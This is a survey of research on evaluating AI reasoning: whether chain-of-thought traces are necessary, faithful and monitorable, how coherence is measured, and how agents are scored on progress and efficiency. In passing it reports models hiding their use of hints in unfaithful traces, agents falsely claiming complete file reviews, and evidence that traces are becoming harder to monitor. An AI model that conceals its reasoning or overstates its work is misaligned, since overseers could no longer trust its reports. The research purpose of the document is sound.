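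*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that for a transformer (the design behind current language models) of any fixed depth, there are chain-following problems on which it can't score perfectly if it has to answer immediately. Allowing a constant number of written steps doesn't help, so the trace has to grow with the problem. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that if a trace lifts accuracy above what one pass can achieve, its tokens must build on one another over a growing number of steps, which means the trace contributes to the computation.

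#### How large is large enough?

The proofs may not apply to problems of ordinary size. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu about applying a series of functions one after another. A transformer with L layers must fail at a task with L such steps if

H × d × p ≤ n^(1/16ᴸ)

where n is the size of the problem, H is the number of attention heads in each layer (the parts that move information between tokens), d is the size of each head, and p is the number of bits per number. Take 32 heads of size 128 and 16-bit numbers, which gives 65,536 on the left. With a single layer, the theorem guarantees failure only when n is at least 65,536¹⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. Every further layer makes the required n vastly larger.

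Real models may well fail on much smaller problems, and the paper uses the theorem only to motivate its experiments. But this bound cannot show that a model needed its trace for a particular exam question, so that has to be measured.

#### Reasoning without text

Models can also carry out several reasoning steps within one forward pass. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku internally represented Texas and then combined it with the fact that its capital is Austin. When Anthropic replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento, so the model had used an intermediate step that it never wrote down.

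Some designs allow many more hidden steps. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a transformer that runs the same block of layers repeatedly and keeps its intermediate reasoning in internal states rather than in text. Nwadike and colleagues reply that such systems need a cap on the number of repetitions to train and run efficiently. If a block of L layers can run at most r times, a pass has at most r × L sequential steps, which is still a fixed limit. The argument therefore still holds, but fewer practical problems exceed the limit.

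A leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, may already work this way. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that Astra is a "looped" transformer. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers say Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text.

#### Text that people can't read

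Even if a model must do part of its reasoning in text, people may not be able to understand it. *Ceiling of a Task* notes that its results don't require a trace to be faithful or readable. Young cites earlier work showing that language models can encode reasoning in text in a way that human readers can't interpret. The paraphrasing test found no sign of this in a 2023 model, but developers would have to repeat the test on each new model, since the proofs give no reason to expect the same result.

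### Informative without being complete

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested whether traces are readable when a model needs them. METR observed that Anthropic's hints were very simple. A model can understand "the answer is A" in a single pass, without needing to write about it. METR therefore created 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a record of a code change that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

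The researchers used mathematics questions that had whole-number answers and that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts. If the model got one right after seeing a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue, because it was very unlikely to guess the number. They also measured how well the model could work out each clue without writing anything. This let them identify the clues that required written reasoning, without relying on a theorem.

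Among 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the trace plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This is a relaxed standard of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The trace passes because it shows the steps, even though the dream is made up. Under a stricter standard that required the trace to acknowledge the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues.

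METR also tested whether a reader could tell when a model had used a clue. It gave OpenAI's o3 the question and the model's full response, but not the clue, and had it classify whether the model had solved the problem or used a clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It was nearly as accurate on clues simple enough to use without writing about them, even though the traces in those cases were often unfaithful by the strict standard.

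This is good evidence that an incomplete trace can still be useful, but a detector's value also depends on how rare the behaviour is. If one run in 1,000 used a clue, then in 100,000 runs the detector would catch 99 of the 100 cases and raise about 3,800 false alarms. Only about 2.5% of its warnings would be correct, which may be acceptable if people can check them with little effort.

The models in METR's study usually did not use the clues, so the researchers had to write an unnatural prompt to make them do so. That prompt may also have made the models more likely to mention the clues. Taking an answer from a clue also looks very different from solving a hard mathematics problem, whereas other hidden influences, such as a slight preference for one job applicant over another, might leave fewer signs.

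### Are traces becoming less informative?

METR's experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3, all from 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to control their reasoning traces. This makes it less likely that a model could deliberately keep something out of its trace.

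By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase this control. It also found that models reason better without a trace when they have lower *perplexity*, meaning that they predict text more accurately, and after some design changes. Lower perplexity is a main goal of early training, so developers may make traces less necessary without intending to. OpenAI calls both this control and the ability to reason without a trace imperfect measures of how well a trace reveals what a model is doing, but it expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

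*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reaches a similar conclusion based on testing models before their release. It reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. METR's figure of three runs in 21,272 therefore may not hold for a model released in late 2026. draganover wants every leading developer to publish, as OpenAI has, how its models' perplexity relates to the length of the tasks they can do without written reasoning.

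Training may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a stage of training that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. In simplified form, the reward is the mutual information

I(trace; output) = H(output) − H(output | trace)

where H is uncertainty, so the reward is high when reading the trace makes the output much easier to predict. The researchers tried this on three models whose traces had become less useful for monitoring, and all three improved. However, a trace can predict an output well without giving the reason for it. A model influenced by the professor could write a clear argument for C that never mentions the professor, and the reader would still correctly predict C.

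### Scoring only what an agent did

Evaluators of agents can avoid much of this problem by scoring actions instead of written reasoning. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a program that checks which documents an agent searched for, opened and cited, and whether it had permission to use them. For example, a user might ask whether a company wrote a report after an incident. When the right answer is "no", the agent earns full marks only if it also looked where such a report would be. By default, the search counts for 70% of the score on these questions and the answer for 30%.

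In one case, two leading models acting as judges gave an agent's plausible response at least 0.85 out of 1, even though the agent had never opened the document its answer depended on. Flynt's program gave the response 0.000. A single case doesn't show how often judges make this mistake, but agents in OverclaimBench also falsely claimed to have done complete file reviews, which is a similar reason to trust the log over the agent's own account.

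This approach has two limits. A model that solves a mathematics problem without tools takes no actions, so an evaluator can score only its text and answer. The log also can't show whether a document the agent opened influenced its answer. To find out, an evaluator would have to change the document and see whether the answer changes, much as Lanham and colleagues did with the trace.

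## Coherence as a measure of intelligence

A trace can accurately reflect how a model reached its answer and still be muddled. Researchers call a trace *coherent* if its parts fit together, and some theorists treat coherence as the mark of intelligence. But the word has at least four meanings, each of which needs its own measure.

| Kind of coherence | What an evaluator compares | A simple measure |
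|---|---|---|
| Between neighbouring steps | Each step with the next | Number of abrupt changes of subject |
| In the whole argument | All the steps with one another | Share of steps in abandoned branches |
| Across runs | Repeated or slightly altered attempts at one task | Share of the error that varies from run to run |
| Across abilities | Scores for different skills | A mean that penalises low scores |

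A system can have one kind of coherence without the others. For example, a model may write an orderly argument for one answer today and an equally orderly one for a different answer tomorrow.

### Neighbouring steps and whole chains

To measure the fit between neighbouring steps, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens*, convert each step into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then count the *thematic shifts*:

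TS = number of steps i for which cos(eᵢ, eᵢ₊₁) < τ

Here eᵢ is the embedding of step i, cos measures how similar two embeddings are, and τ is a threshold. They also count redundant steps, which are too similar to something earlier in the chain. Both faults contributed to poorer reasoning in longer chains.

Solving a problem may require a change of subject, as when a solver turns a geometry question into algebra. Similarity between steps also shows little about whether a step is right. Either "12 × 5 = 60" or "12 × 5 = 50" could follow "12 × 10 = 120" without a change of subject, though only the first is correct.

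For the whole chain, Wang and colleagues propose an *Alignment Score*, which they calculate as follows:

1. People choose a correct, well-structured chain for each question from chains that models have written. The tested model sees this reference chain as an example to imitate.
2. For every pair of steps in a chain, a second model estimates the probabilities that one step entails the other, contradicts it, or does neither.
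3. The researchers calculate the entropy of these three probabilities, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is high when the second model is unsure how the steps are related.
4. They compare the pattern of entropies in the tested model's chain with the pattern in the reference chain. If D is the difference between the patterns, on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is 100 × (1 − D).

On 1,024 science questions, the average scores of eight models ranged from 76.0 (Falcon-7B) to 84.0 (DeepSeek-R1). These scores correlated with results on three ordinary benchmarks at 0.83 to 0.88.

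That is a respectable result for eight models, but the formula does not distinguish entailment from contradiction. If the second model gives an 80% chance of entailment and 10% to each alternative, the entropy is 0.92 bits, and it is the same if the 80% goes to contradiction instead. A chain whose steps contradict one another could therefore match the reference as well as one whose steps support one another. Since the tested model has an example to copy, the score may also partly reflect how well it imitates that example.

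Comparisons between short and long chains are also unreliable. Seven of the eight models scored highest on questions that required two links of reasoning. But the method rescales each chain's entropies to add up to 1, so a chain with only two steps, and hence one pair, would nearly always score 100 whatever its content.

### Turning reasoning into a graph

A list of steps doesn't show which steps depend on which. In the calculation of 12 × 15, the sum 120 + 60 depends on the products 12 × 10 and 12 × 5, which don't depend on each other. A graph can show this with a node for each step and an arrow from each product to the sum.

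Researchers have built such graphs in different ways. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) links each step in a trace, in order, to the earlier steps it depends on, so the graph shows where the reasoning progresses, branches and merges. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) links each step to the whole set of steps that jointly support it. *The Shape of Reasoning* (2025) measures the geometric shape of the steps' embeddings instead of building an explicit graph. These measures tracked the quality of solutions to competition problems better than standard graph measures did, but the paper warns against reading a loop in the shape as a detour in the reasoning.

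In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested how much can be learned from the structure of a reasoning trace alone. They split traces at words such as "therefore" and "however", and used a small language model to label how each step depended on earlier ones. After merging steps that repeated the same content, they trained a neural network to predict whether the final answer was right from the resulting graph, without the text of the steps.

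On graduate-level science questions, the network's predictions were right 64.8 to 70.5% of the time, depending on which of three models had written the traces. Predictions based on trace length were right 57.6 to 65.9% of the time, so using structure improved accuracy by only three to eight percentage points. For correct traces, the network relied most on the first fifth or quarter of the steps, where the model usually planned its approach. For incorrect ones, it relied more on steps where the model tried to combine many lines of reasoning at once.

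The same kind of graph also identified about two thirds of redundant steps, but only 7.9% of *hallucinated* steps, which contain false or invented content. It misses many of these because a false step can connect to other steps in the same way as a correct one. In the 12 × 15 example, if a model writes 12 × 5 = 50 and then 120 + 50 = 180, the two products still lead to the sum, so the graph doesn't change.

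### Are faithfulness, coherence and utility separate qualities?

A judge that reads the text could notice the 50. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, had the model GPT-4o-mini rate traces from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- *Faithfulness* means that the trace is internally consistent and hides no shortcuts.
- *Coherence* means that the steps follow on logically.
- *Utility* means that each step contributes to the solution and calculates correctly.
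- *Factuality* means that the trace keeps to the facts of the problem and invents nothing.

They rescale each rating s to (s − 1)/4 and average the four. Ratings for faithfulness, coherence and utility correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.98, but factuality correlated with the other three at only 0.35 to 0.61.

Two things can be closely correlated and still be different, like the lengths of people's arms and legs. Perhaps traces that are good in one of these ways tend to be good in all three. But the definitions also overlap, since an internal contradiction counts against both faithfulness and coherence. The judge also sees the correct answer, so it may lower every rating when the model's answer is wrong.

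An experiment could separate these explanations by damaging one quality at a time. For example, adding true but pointless steps to a sound solution should lower utility and leave the other ratings unchanged. Without such evidence, it is safer to treat the three ratings as one measure of logical quality. A judge that sees only the text can't tell what produced the answer, so the "faithfulness" rated here is different from what hint tests measure.

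If the three ratings all measure logical quality, it makes up three quarters of the score. A trace with ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 1 would score 0.75, so a well-organised solution with invented facts can still score well.

Ten people also rated a sample of traces, and 78% of the judge's ratings were within one point of theirs. Two raters who each picked a number from 1 to 5 at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time, so the correlation of 0.73 between the judge's ratings and the people's is better evidence of agreement.

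#### Scoring only the confident traces

The *Filtered Reasoning Score* is the average score of the traces in which a model is most confident. Pathak and colleagues sampled 16 traces for each problem, estimated confidence from the probabilities the model gave to its least likely tokens, and kept the most confident 10%. They reason that these traces matter most in practice because many systems use confidence to choose which answer to show.

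The filter changed the ranking of the nine small open models tested. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest accuracy, at 73.5%, but ranked seventh with the filter. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 ranked second with an accuracy of 42.9%. On one mathematics benchmark, two models had exactly the same accuracy but differed by 16.5 points out of 100 on the new score.

A low score doesn't always mean bad reasoning. Phi-4-Reasoning's most confident traces had the right answer 79.3% of the time, slightly more often than those of the top-ranked model, but Phi-4-Reasoning scored 18.8 points lower. Many of these traces contained a short, correct solution followed by repetitive text. The repetition made the model look confident and led the judge to mark it down. A developer could perhaps fix this by making the model stop sooner.

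Pathak and colleagues also found that the score predicts whether picking a model's most confident trace gives better reasoning than picking one at random (a correlation of 0.49). Some of that correlation is built in, since both quantities rise when the most confident traces get high ratings. A model's score on one benchmark also had an average correlation of 0.42 with its accuracy on another, which is a more independent result. Showing that the score is worth the extra work would require evidence that it predicts accuracy on the second benchmark better than accuracy on the first does.

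### Removing the answer

A judge that knows the correct answer may be grading the answer rather than the reasoning, and automatic detectors of wrong responses can have the same fault. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors by changing only the end of each reasoning trace. In one test, FORCE, they replaced every final answer with the correct one. In the other, REMOVE, they deleted the steps that stated an answer. Each detector then had to identify the responses that had originally been wrong.

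The reported AUC is the probability that a detector gives a wrong response a more suspicious score than a right one, so guessing gives 50%. One detector, RACE, is meant to assess reasoning as well as answers. On science questions answered by the model Gemma 3, its AUC was 59% under REMOVE and 24% under FORCE. A detector that checks only for repeated final answers necessarily fell to 50% under FORCE, because all the answers were the same.

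A large change under FORCE isn't always a fault, though. If a model calculates 120 + 50 = 170 and the researchers change its answer to 180, the answer no longer follows from the working. A careful reader should notice the mismatch and become more suspicious. REMOVE is a cleaner test because it doesn't create this mismatch.

Zollicoffer and colleagues also built their own detector, TRACT, which uses 11 simple text features. It counts question marks, checks whether words such as "perhaps" become more frequent, tracks step lengths, and measures how much vocabulary ten attempts at the same question share. Under REMOVE, TRACT's AUC was above 50% in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and typically about 70%, so traces contain some evidence of error even without their answers.

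TRACT's scores barely changed between the two tests, largely because it is designed to ignore the announced answer. It gives one score to all ten attempts at a question, so the score doesn't show which of them went wrong. It may mostly be detecting hard questions, on which models hedge and disagree with themselves. It doesn't check any steps, as Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge, so it could miss a mistake that a model makes confidently every time.

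Answers are also useful evidence. Combining TRACT with the best other detector raised its average AUC on unaltered traces by 5 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model.

### Do errors become less consistent as reasoning lengthens?

TRACT's comparison of ten attempts partly measures coherence across runs. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this kind of coherence in models' mistakes. They wanted to know whether future AI systems are more likely to fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They split a model's error into two parts:

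error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the target, and variance is how much its behaviour differs between runs. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by error.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gets it wrong in a fraction e of its runs. With squared error, bias² is 2e² and variance is 2e(1 − e), so error-incoherence is 1 − e. A model that is wrong every time scores 0, and one that is wrong one time in ten scores 0.9. Over many such questions, error-incoherence is the chance that a model that got a question wrong would get it right on another try. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a different formula for error but found similar patterns with squared error.

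They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually ran each question at least 30 times. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning and on coding tasks that took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were less consistent.

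*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* offers a different explanation for this comparison. On many questions, short plausible arguments may lead to only one or two of the answer options, while longer ones could lead to several. Wrong answers would then vary more in longer attempts because of how the questions are written, not because the models become less coherent. The data are compatible with both explanations. Either way, an evaluator who sees an unusually long attempt has some reason to run the task again.

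Asking models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it more reliably, because averaging divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. But an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't average that action with others.

Model size had no consistent effect on error-incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, while on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the results were noisy. The paper's abstract emphasises that larger models were more incoherent in several settings. In *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, LessWrong user RobertM calls this a selective reading of the results. The researchers' revised summary says only that the relationship between size and incoherence is inconsistent.

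RobertM also objects to the name, because a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. One of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that even the narrower idea combines failures with different causes and remedies.

Error-incoherence is therefore a poor measure of intelligence, although it can help predict what kind of mistake a model will make. In the two-answer example, a model that improves from 50% to 90% accuracy becomes more "incoherent". Some variation is also deliberate. A good player of rock-paper-scissors has to be unpredictable, and a novelist who asks a model for ten plots wants them to be different.

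### Balance across abilities

The fourth kind of coherence concerns a profile of abilities, not a trajectory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, starts from work by Hendrycks and colleagues, who scored models on ten abilities drawn from a theory of human intelligence and averaged the results. With an ordinary average, strength in mathematics can make up for having no long-term memory. Fourati thinks general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area.

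He uses the *generalised mean* of n scores:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. Suppose a system has abilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1.

| Exponent | Type of mean | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | Arithmetic | (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 3 | 0.63 |
| p = 0 (as a limit) | Geometric | (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/3) | 0.43 |
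| p = −1 | Harmonic | 3 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.1) | 0.25 |

If all three abilities were 0.63, the three means would be the same. Fourati averages Mₚ over all exponents p from −1 to 1, which gives about 0.43 for the unequal abilities in this example. On his measure, GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 58%, and GPT-4 scores 7%, compared with 27%.

GPT-5's low score depends heavily on one ability, storing long-term memories. It scored zero there, and a single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Because the mean covers ten abilities, a replacement 1,000 times smaller would halve it to 8%, even with the same test results.

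To support the lower scores, Fourati points out that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning test, and that GPT-4 scored about 6% on another. This is weak support because the tests have different scales, so there is no reason to expect 24% on one to correspond to 18% on another, and two models are too few to show a pattern.

The main difficulty is deciding which weaknesses other abilities can make up for. A blind person who scores 90% on nine abilities and zero on vision has an arithmetic mean of 81%, but a geometric mean of only 23% if Fourati's tiny number is a millionth of the full score. Few people would conclude that the person lacks general intelligence. An AI agent can similarly make up for some of its poor memory if its scaffold lets it keep notes.

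Fourati is right that an average can hide a serious gap. An employer who needs an assistant to remember last month's decisions should care more about the zero for memory than about the 58%. But the employer can see that zero in the ten separate scores without choosing an exponent.

### Theories that define intelligence as coherence

Some writers use coherence to define intelligence. Freeman, in *From Computation to Coherence* (2025), proposes that a system S has general intelligence if and only if it meets three conditions:

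F(S) ⇔ I(S) ∧ R(S) ∧ N(S)

I(S) means that the system interprets new information in light of what it has already accepted. R(S) means that it treats its past statements as commitments, which it must keep, revise or withdraw. N(S) means that it has its own standards for deciding which commitments to revise. Freeman argues that current language models produce fluent text without meeting these conditions.

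He also sketches a system that would meet them. It stores each claim in a graph with the reasons for it. If two claims conflict, it works out what would follow from dropping each one, picks the better option, records why, and rechecks the claims that depended on the one it dropped. An evaluator could use this record to see why the system had dropped a claim.

Freeman proposes to track the system's coherence over time t with a "symbolic density":

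D(S, t) = D∞ − K / tᵅ

D∞ is the highest level the system can reach, K reflects unresolved contradictions, and α sets how quickly the system recovers. If these three are positive constants, D can only rise. Freeman intends D to fall when contradictions build up, which requires K to change, so anyone using the formula first needs a way to measure K. Nobody has tested the theory on a working system, and Freeman says validation must wait until someone builds one.

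Parra (2026) defines "Δ-coherence" as the stability of a system's trajectory when something disturbs it or it interacts with others. He suggests that hallucination, growing bias and unstable reasoning are breakdowns of this stability. In a related paper, he divides coherence into logical consistency, stability over time, robustness to disturbance, and preservation of the system's identity. A system could do well on some of these and badly on others, so a single score would not show which had failed.

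Parra describes an observational analysis and a controlled interaction protocol, but his abstract gives no figures for how well Δ-coherence predicts any of these failures. A later paper calls the measure falsifiable and proposes a laboratory protocol to test it. An evaluator could first check whether models with low Δ-coherence hallucinate more often on new questions than similarly accurate models with high Δ-coherence.

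### A consistent falsehood and a messy success

In the eighteenth century, many chemists believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Phlogiston doesn't exist, but the theory explained a good deal, and its explanations fit together. According to the theory, a candle in a sealed jar goes out because the air can't absorb any more phlogiston, and charcoal leaves little ash because it is mostly phlogiston.

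A model that reasoned from this theory could do well on most of the measures above. Its steps would stay on the subject and support one another, and it would give the same answers every time. Its errors would be pure bias, so its error-incoherence would be zero. Such cases also occur in ordinary traces. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn traces into graphs and mark the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. They note that a trace can reach a wrong answer with no steps marked as failed, even when Claude identifies the answer as wrong.

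Freeman might reply that an intelligent system revises its theory when it meets a contradiction, but a revision can preserve a false theory. Phlogiston theory held that metals lose phlogiston when they burn, yet they gain weight. Some defenders suggested that phlogiston had negative weight, which removed the contradiction and kept the false theory. Coherence is therefore more useful for finding errors than for ruling them out, because a contradiction shows that at least one claim is false, while claims that agree may all be false.

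The opposite case is a disorderly search that succeeds. Suppose a model has to factorise 221. It tries 7, 3, 11, 2 and 5, none of which works, and then finds that 221 = 13 × 17. Feng and colleagues measure this kind of disorder with the *failed-step fraction*:

FSF = (steps in abandoned attempts) / (all steps)

If each trial is one step, the model's FSF is 5/6, or 0.83. A model that guessed 13 on its first trial would score 0 without doing anything cleverer.

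In general, though, failed attempts are a bad sign. Feng and colleagues compared 16 traces for each question from each of ten models and found that traces with a lower FSF were more often correct. This held for every model in both mathematics and science, and FSF predicted correctness better than trace length did. When they generated 64 traces for each problem and chose the one with the lowest FSF, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose by up to 10%.

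They also deleted the failed attempts from traces that had reached a wrong answer and let the model continue. Its accuracy rose substantially, which suggests that abandoned attempts can cause later errors. When someone factors 221, by contrast, ruling out 7 doesn't make them more likely to get 13 wrong.

*Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis* (2025) found instead that broader exploration was associated with correct answers. The two results can be reconciled because Feng and colleagues compared ordinary attempts at the same question, while this study included methods that deliberately make a model explore several branches. It also found that the final path to a correct answer tended to be simple, even when the search around it was not.

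An evaluator can therefore grade the search and the final argument separately. For 221, the argument is a single multiplication that anyone can check, and the five failed trials don't make it less convincing.

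## Scoring progress, efficiency and recovery in agents

A model that tries 7, 3 and 11 before finding the correct answer, 13, loses only a little time. An agent that makes a mistake may also spend money, delete a file or email the wrong person. Evaluators can therefore score how far an agent got, what resources it used, and what it did after a mistake.

*Progress* is the share of a task's subgoals that the agent completes. Subgoals are often dependent, meaning that the agent can't do a later one before an earlier one. *Efficiency* compares the cost of reaching a goal with a reference, such as the number of actions a person needs. *Recovery* is a return to useful work after an error. A simple rule for each is

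progress = subgoals completed / feasible subgoals

efficiency = (reference actions / agent's actions)²

recovery = e^(−0.1 × D)

where D is the average number of actions from an error to the next useful one. The second and third rules come from two evaluations described below, ARC-AGI-3 and TRACE.

Suppose an agent has to find a customer's latest invoice, enter the amount in a spreadsheet, save the spreadsheet as a PDF and email it to an accountant. At action 2 it opens last month's invoice. It types in the wrong amount, notices the invoice's date, and opens the right invoice at action 7. By action 12 it has corrected the amount and saved the PDF. A person would have reached that point in 9 actions. The agent then stops without sending the email.

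| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | No email | 0 |
| Progress | 3 / 4 | 0.75 |
| Efficiency, up to the PDF | (9 / 12)² | 0.56 |
| Recovery | e^(−0.1 × 5) | 0.61 |

The outcome score would also be 0 if the agent had never opened the mailbox. A developer can see from the other three scores that the agent corrected its mistake fairly quickly and that the main thing to fix is the missing email.

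### Progress through subgoals

OSWorld is a benchmark in which agents use a desktop computer, and a program checks the files they produce. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, introduced a benchmark that scores the subgoals as well. It has 305 tasks on Linux computers with 2,814 subgoals, or about nine per task. A language model proposed the subgoals and people corrected them. Annotators then went through recorded runs and answered four questions about each step:

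1. Which subgoal was the agent working on?
2. Was that subgoal feasible, given the software and files available?
3. Did the step make progress towards it?
4. Did the step complete it?

This took more than 5,000 hours and produced 67,264 labels. A reviewer also labelled the steps of each run before seeing the annotator's answers. Agreement between reviewer and annotator, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.987 on the subgoal, 0.847 on feasibility, 0.869 on progress and 0.940 on completion.

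Labelling one task took an annotator 5 to 20 hours, which is too slow for testing every new model. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol read whole trajectories, some with hundreds of screenshots, and answer the same questions. The table compares its answers with those of the human reviewers, using an F1 score that gives "yes" and "no" answers equal weight.

| Question | Human reviewers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
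|---|---|---|
| Subgoal targeted | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Feasible | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Progress | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Completed | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The model was too optimistic about feasibility. It labelled only 5.1% of cases infeasible, while people labelled 15.3% infeasible. Reasoning made this worse, since the model labelled 9.7% infeasible with reasoning turned off. Feasibility is also hard for people to judge, because a menu option that seems to be missing may be in an unopened submenu.

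This weakness matters less for the benchmark's main score, which uses the human labels for feasibility and the model's labels only for completion. But that score is the share of tasks in which the agent completes every feasible subgoal, so one wrong label can change a whole task's result. The model labeled 94.1% of subgoals correctly. If its errors were independent, it would label all nine or so subgoals correctly in only about 57% of tasks. The true figure is probably higher, since errors tend to cluster in difficult runs.

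### Reading the OSWorld-Pro scores

Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro and 83.4% on OSWorld. The gap may not be due to the new benchmark's focus on process, because the two benchmarks also differ in other ways. OSWorld-Pro's tasks are longer, use 3.45 applications on average instead of 1.34, and often run on less familiar versions of Linux. It also has a higher step limit, and a model does the marking instead of a program. To isolate the effect of scoring the process, someone would have to mark the same runs both ways.

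The main score also gives no partial credit. An agent that completes eight of nine subgoals fails the task, just as it would under an outcome score, so the share of subgoals completed is more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol finished 74.8% of tasks, about as many as Opus 5, but it completed 93.1% of the feasible subgoals, compared with 85.6% for Opus 5. When Sol failed a task, it came much closer to finishing, on average, than Opus 5 did. If all tasks had the same number of subgoals, Sol would have missed about 27% of the subgoals in the tasks it failed, and Opus 5 about 59%.

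Small differences in the main score mean little, because each model attempted each task only once. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with 77.7%, six tasks ahead of Opus 5.

### When the agent takes another route

A subgoal list can penalise an agent for a good solution that its authors didn't foresee. One OSWorld-Pro task includes making a presentation, and its list puts the agenda slide before the recommendations slide. An agent could make the recommendations slide first and end up with the same presentation. But the labelling rules require each step to belong to the same subgoal as the previous step or to the next one on the list. If the agent went back to add the agenda slide, a judge following these rules couldn't give it credit.

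Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this by leaving out tasks whose subgoals don't depend on one another, but some independent subgoals remained, as this example shows. Agreement between the model and the annotators can't reveal the problem, because both followed the same rule about order.

The list also names an application for each subgoal, so it is unclear how to score an agent that creates the spreadsheet with a short script instead of opening the spreadsheet program. The script is fine if the user only wants the file, but not if the user needs to know that the program works on this computer.

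Evaluators can reduce these penalties by listing a subgoal only if every acceptable route must pass through it. They can describe each subgoal as a state of the computer ("the workbook contains a bar chart") rather than an action ("click Insert"). They can also record an order only where one subgoal depends on another. For example, a table of contents depends on the document having headings, but an agenda slide can be made before or after a recommendations slide.

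Some subgoals deserve credit even if the agent could reach the final state without them. For example, an agent that pays a supplier before getting the required approval has done something wrong, even if the approval arrives later.

When an agent reaches the right final state without completing every subgoal, it may have found a better route or taken a shortcut that the grader wrongly accepted. Someone has to read the log to find out which, because the list of subgoals doesn't distinguish the two cases.

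### Which cost should count?

Efficiency depends on what the evaluator counts. These are averages per task for four models on OSWorld-Pro:

| Model | Tasks completed | Steps | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 53 | 39,595 | $9.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.4% | 60 | 41,377 | $0.51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 76 | 23,493 | $3.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 109 | 40,805 | $2.47 |

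Sol used the fewest steps, Opus 5 used the fewest tokens, and Luna cost the least. Steps vary in size, because an agent can put several mouse and keyboard actions into one step.

Sol averaged 4.9 steps per completed subgoal, and Sonnet 5 averaged 9.9. A low number is good if the agent avoided detours, but it can also mean the agent skipped checking its work, since the annotators' rules generally don't count checking as progress. In runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, agents that checked their results were more likely to succeed. Training an agent only to use fewer steps might teach it to stop checking.

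### Comparing agents with people in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 compares agents' efficiency with people's. It is a set of 135 small puzzle games without instructions, and players must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. The games are meant to test Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning, so the score depends on whether an agent finishes and how many actions it needs.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out the rule. For each level the agent completes, the score is

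level score = (human actions / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

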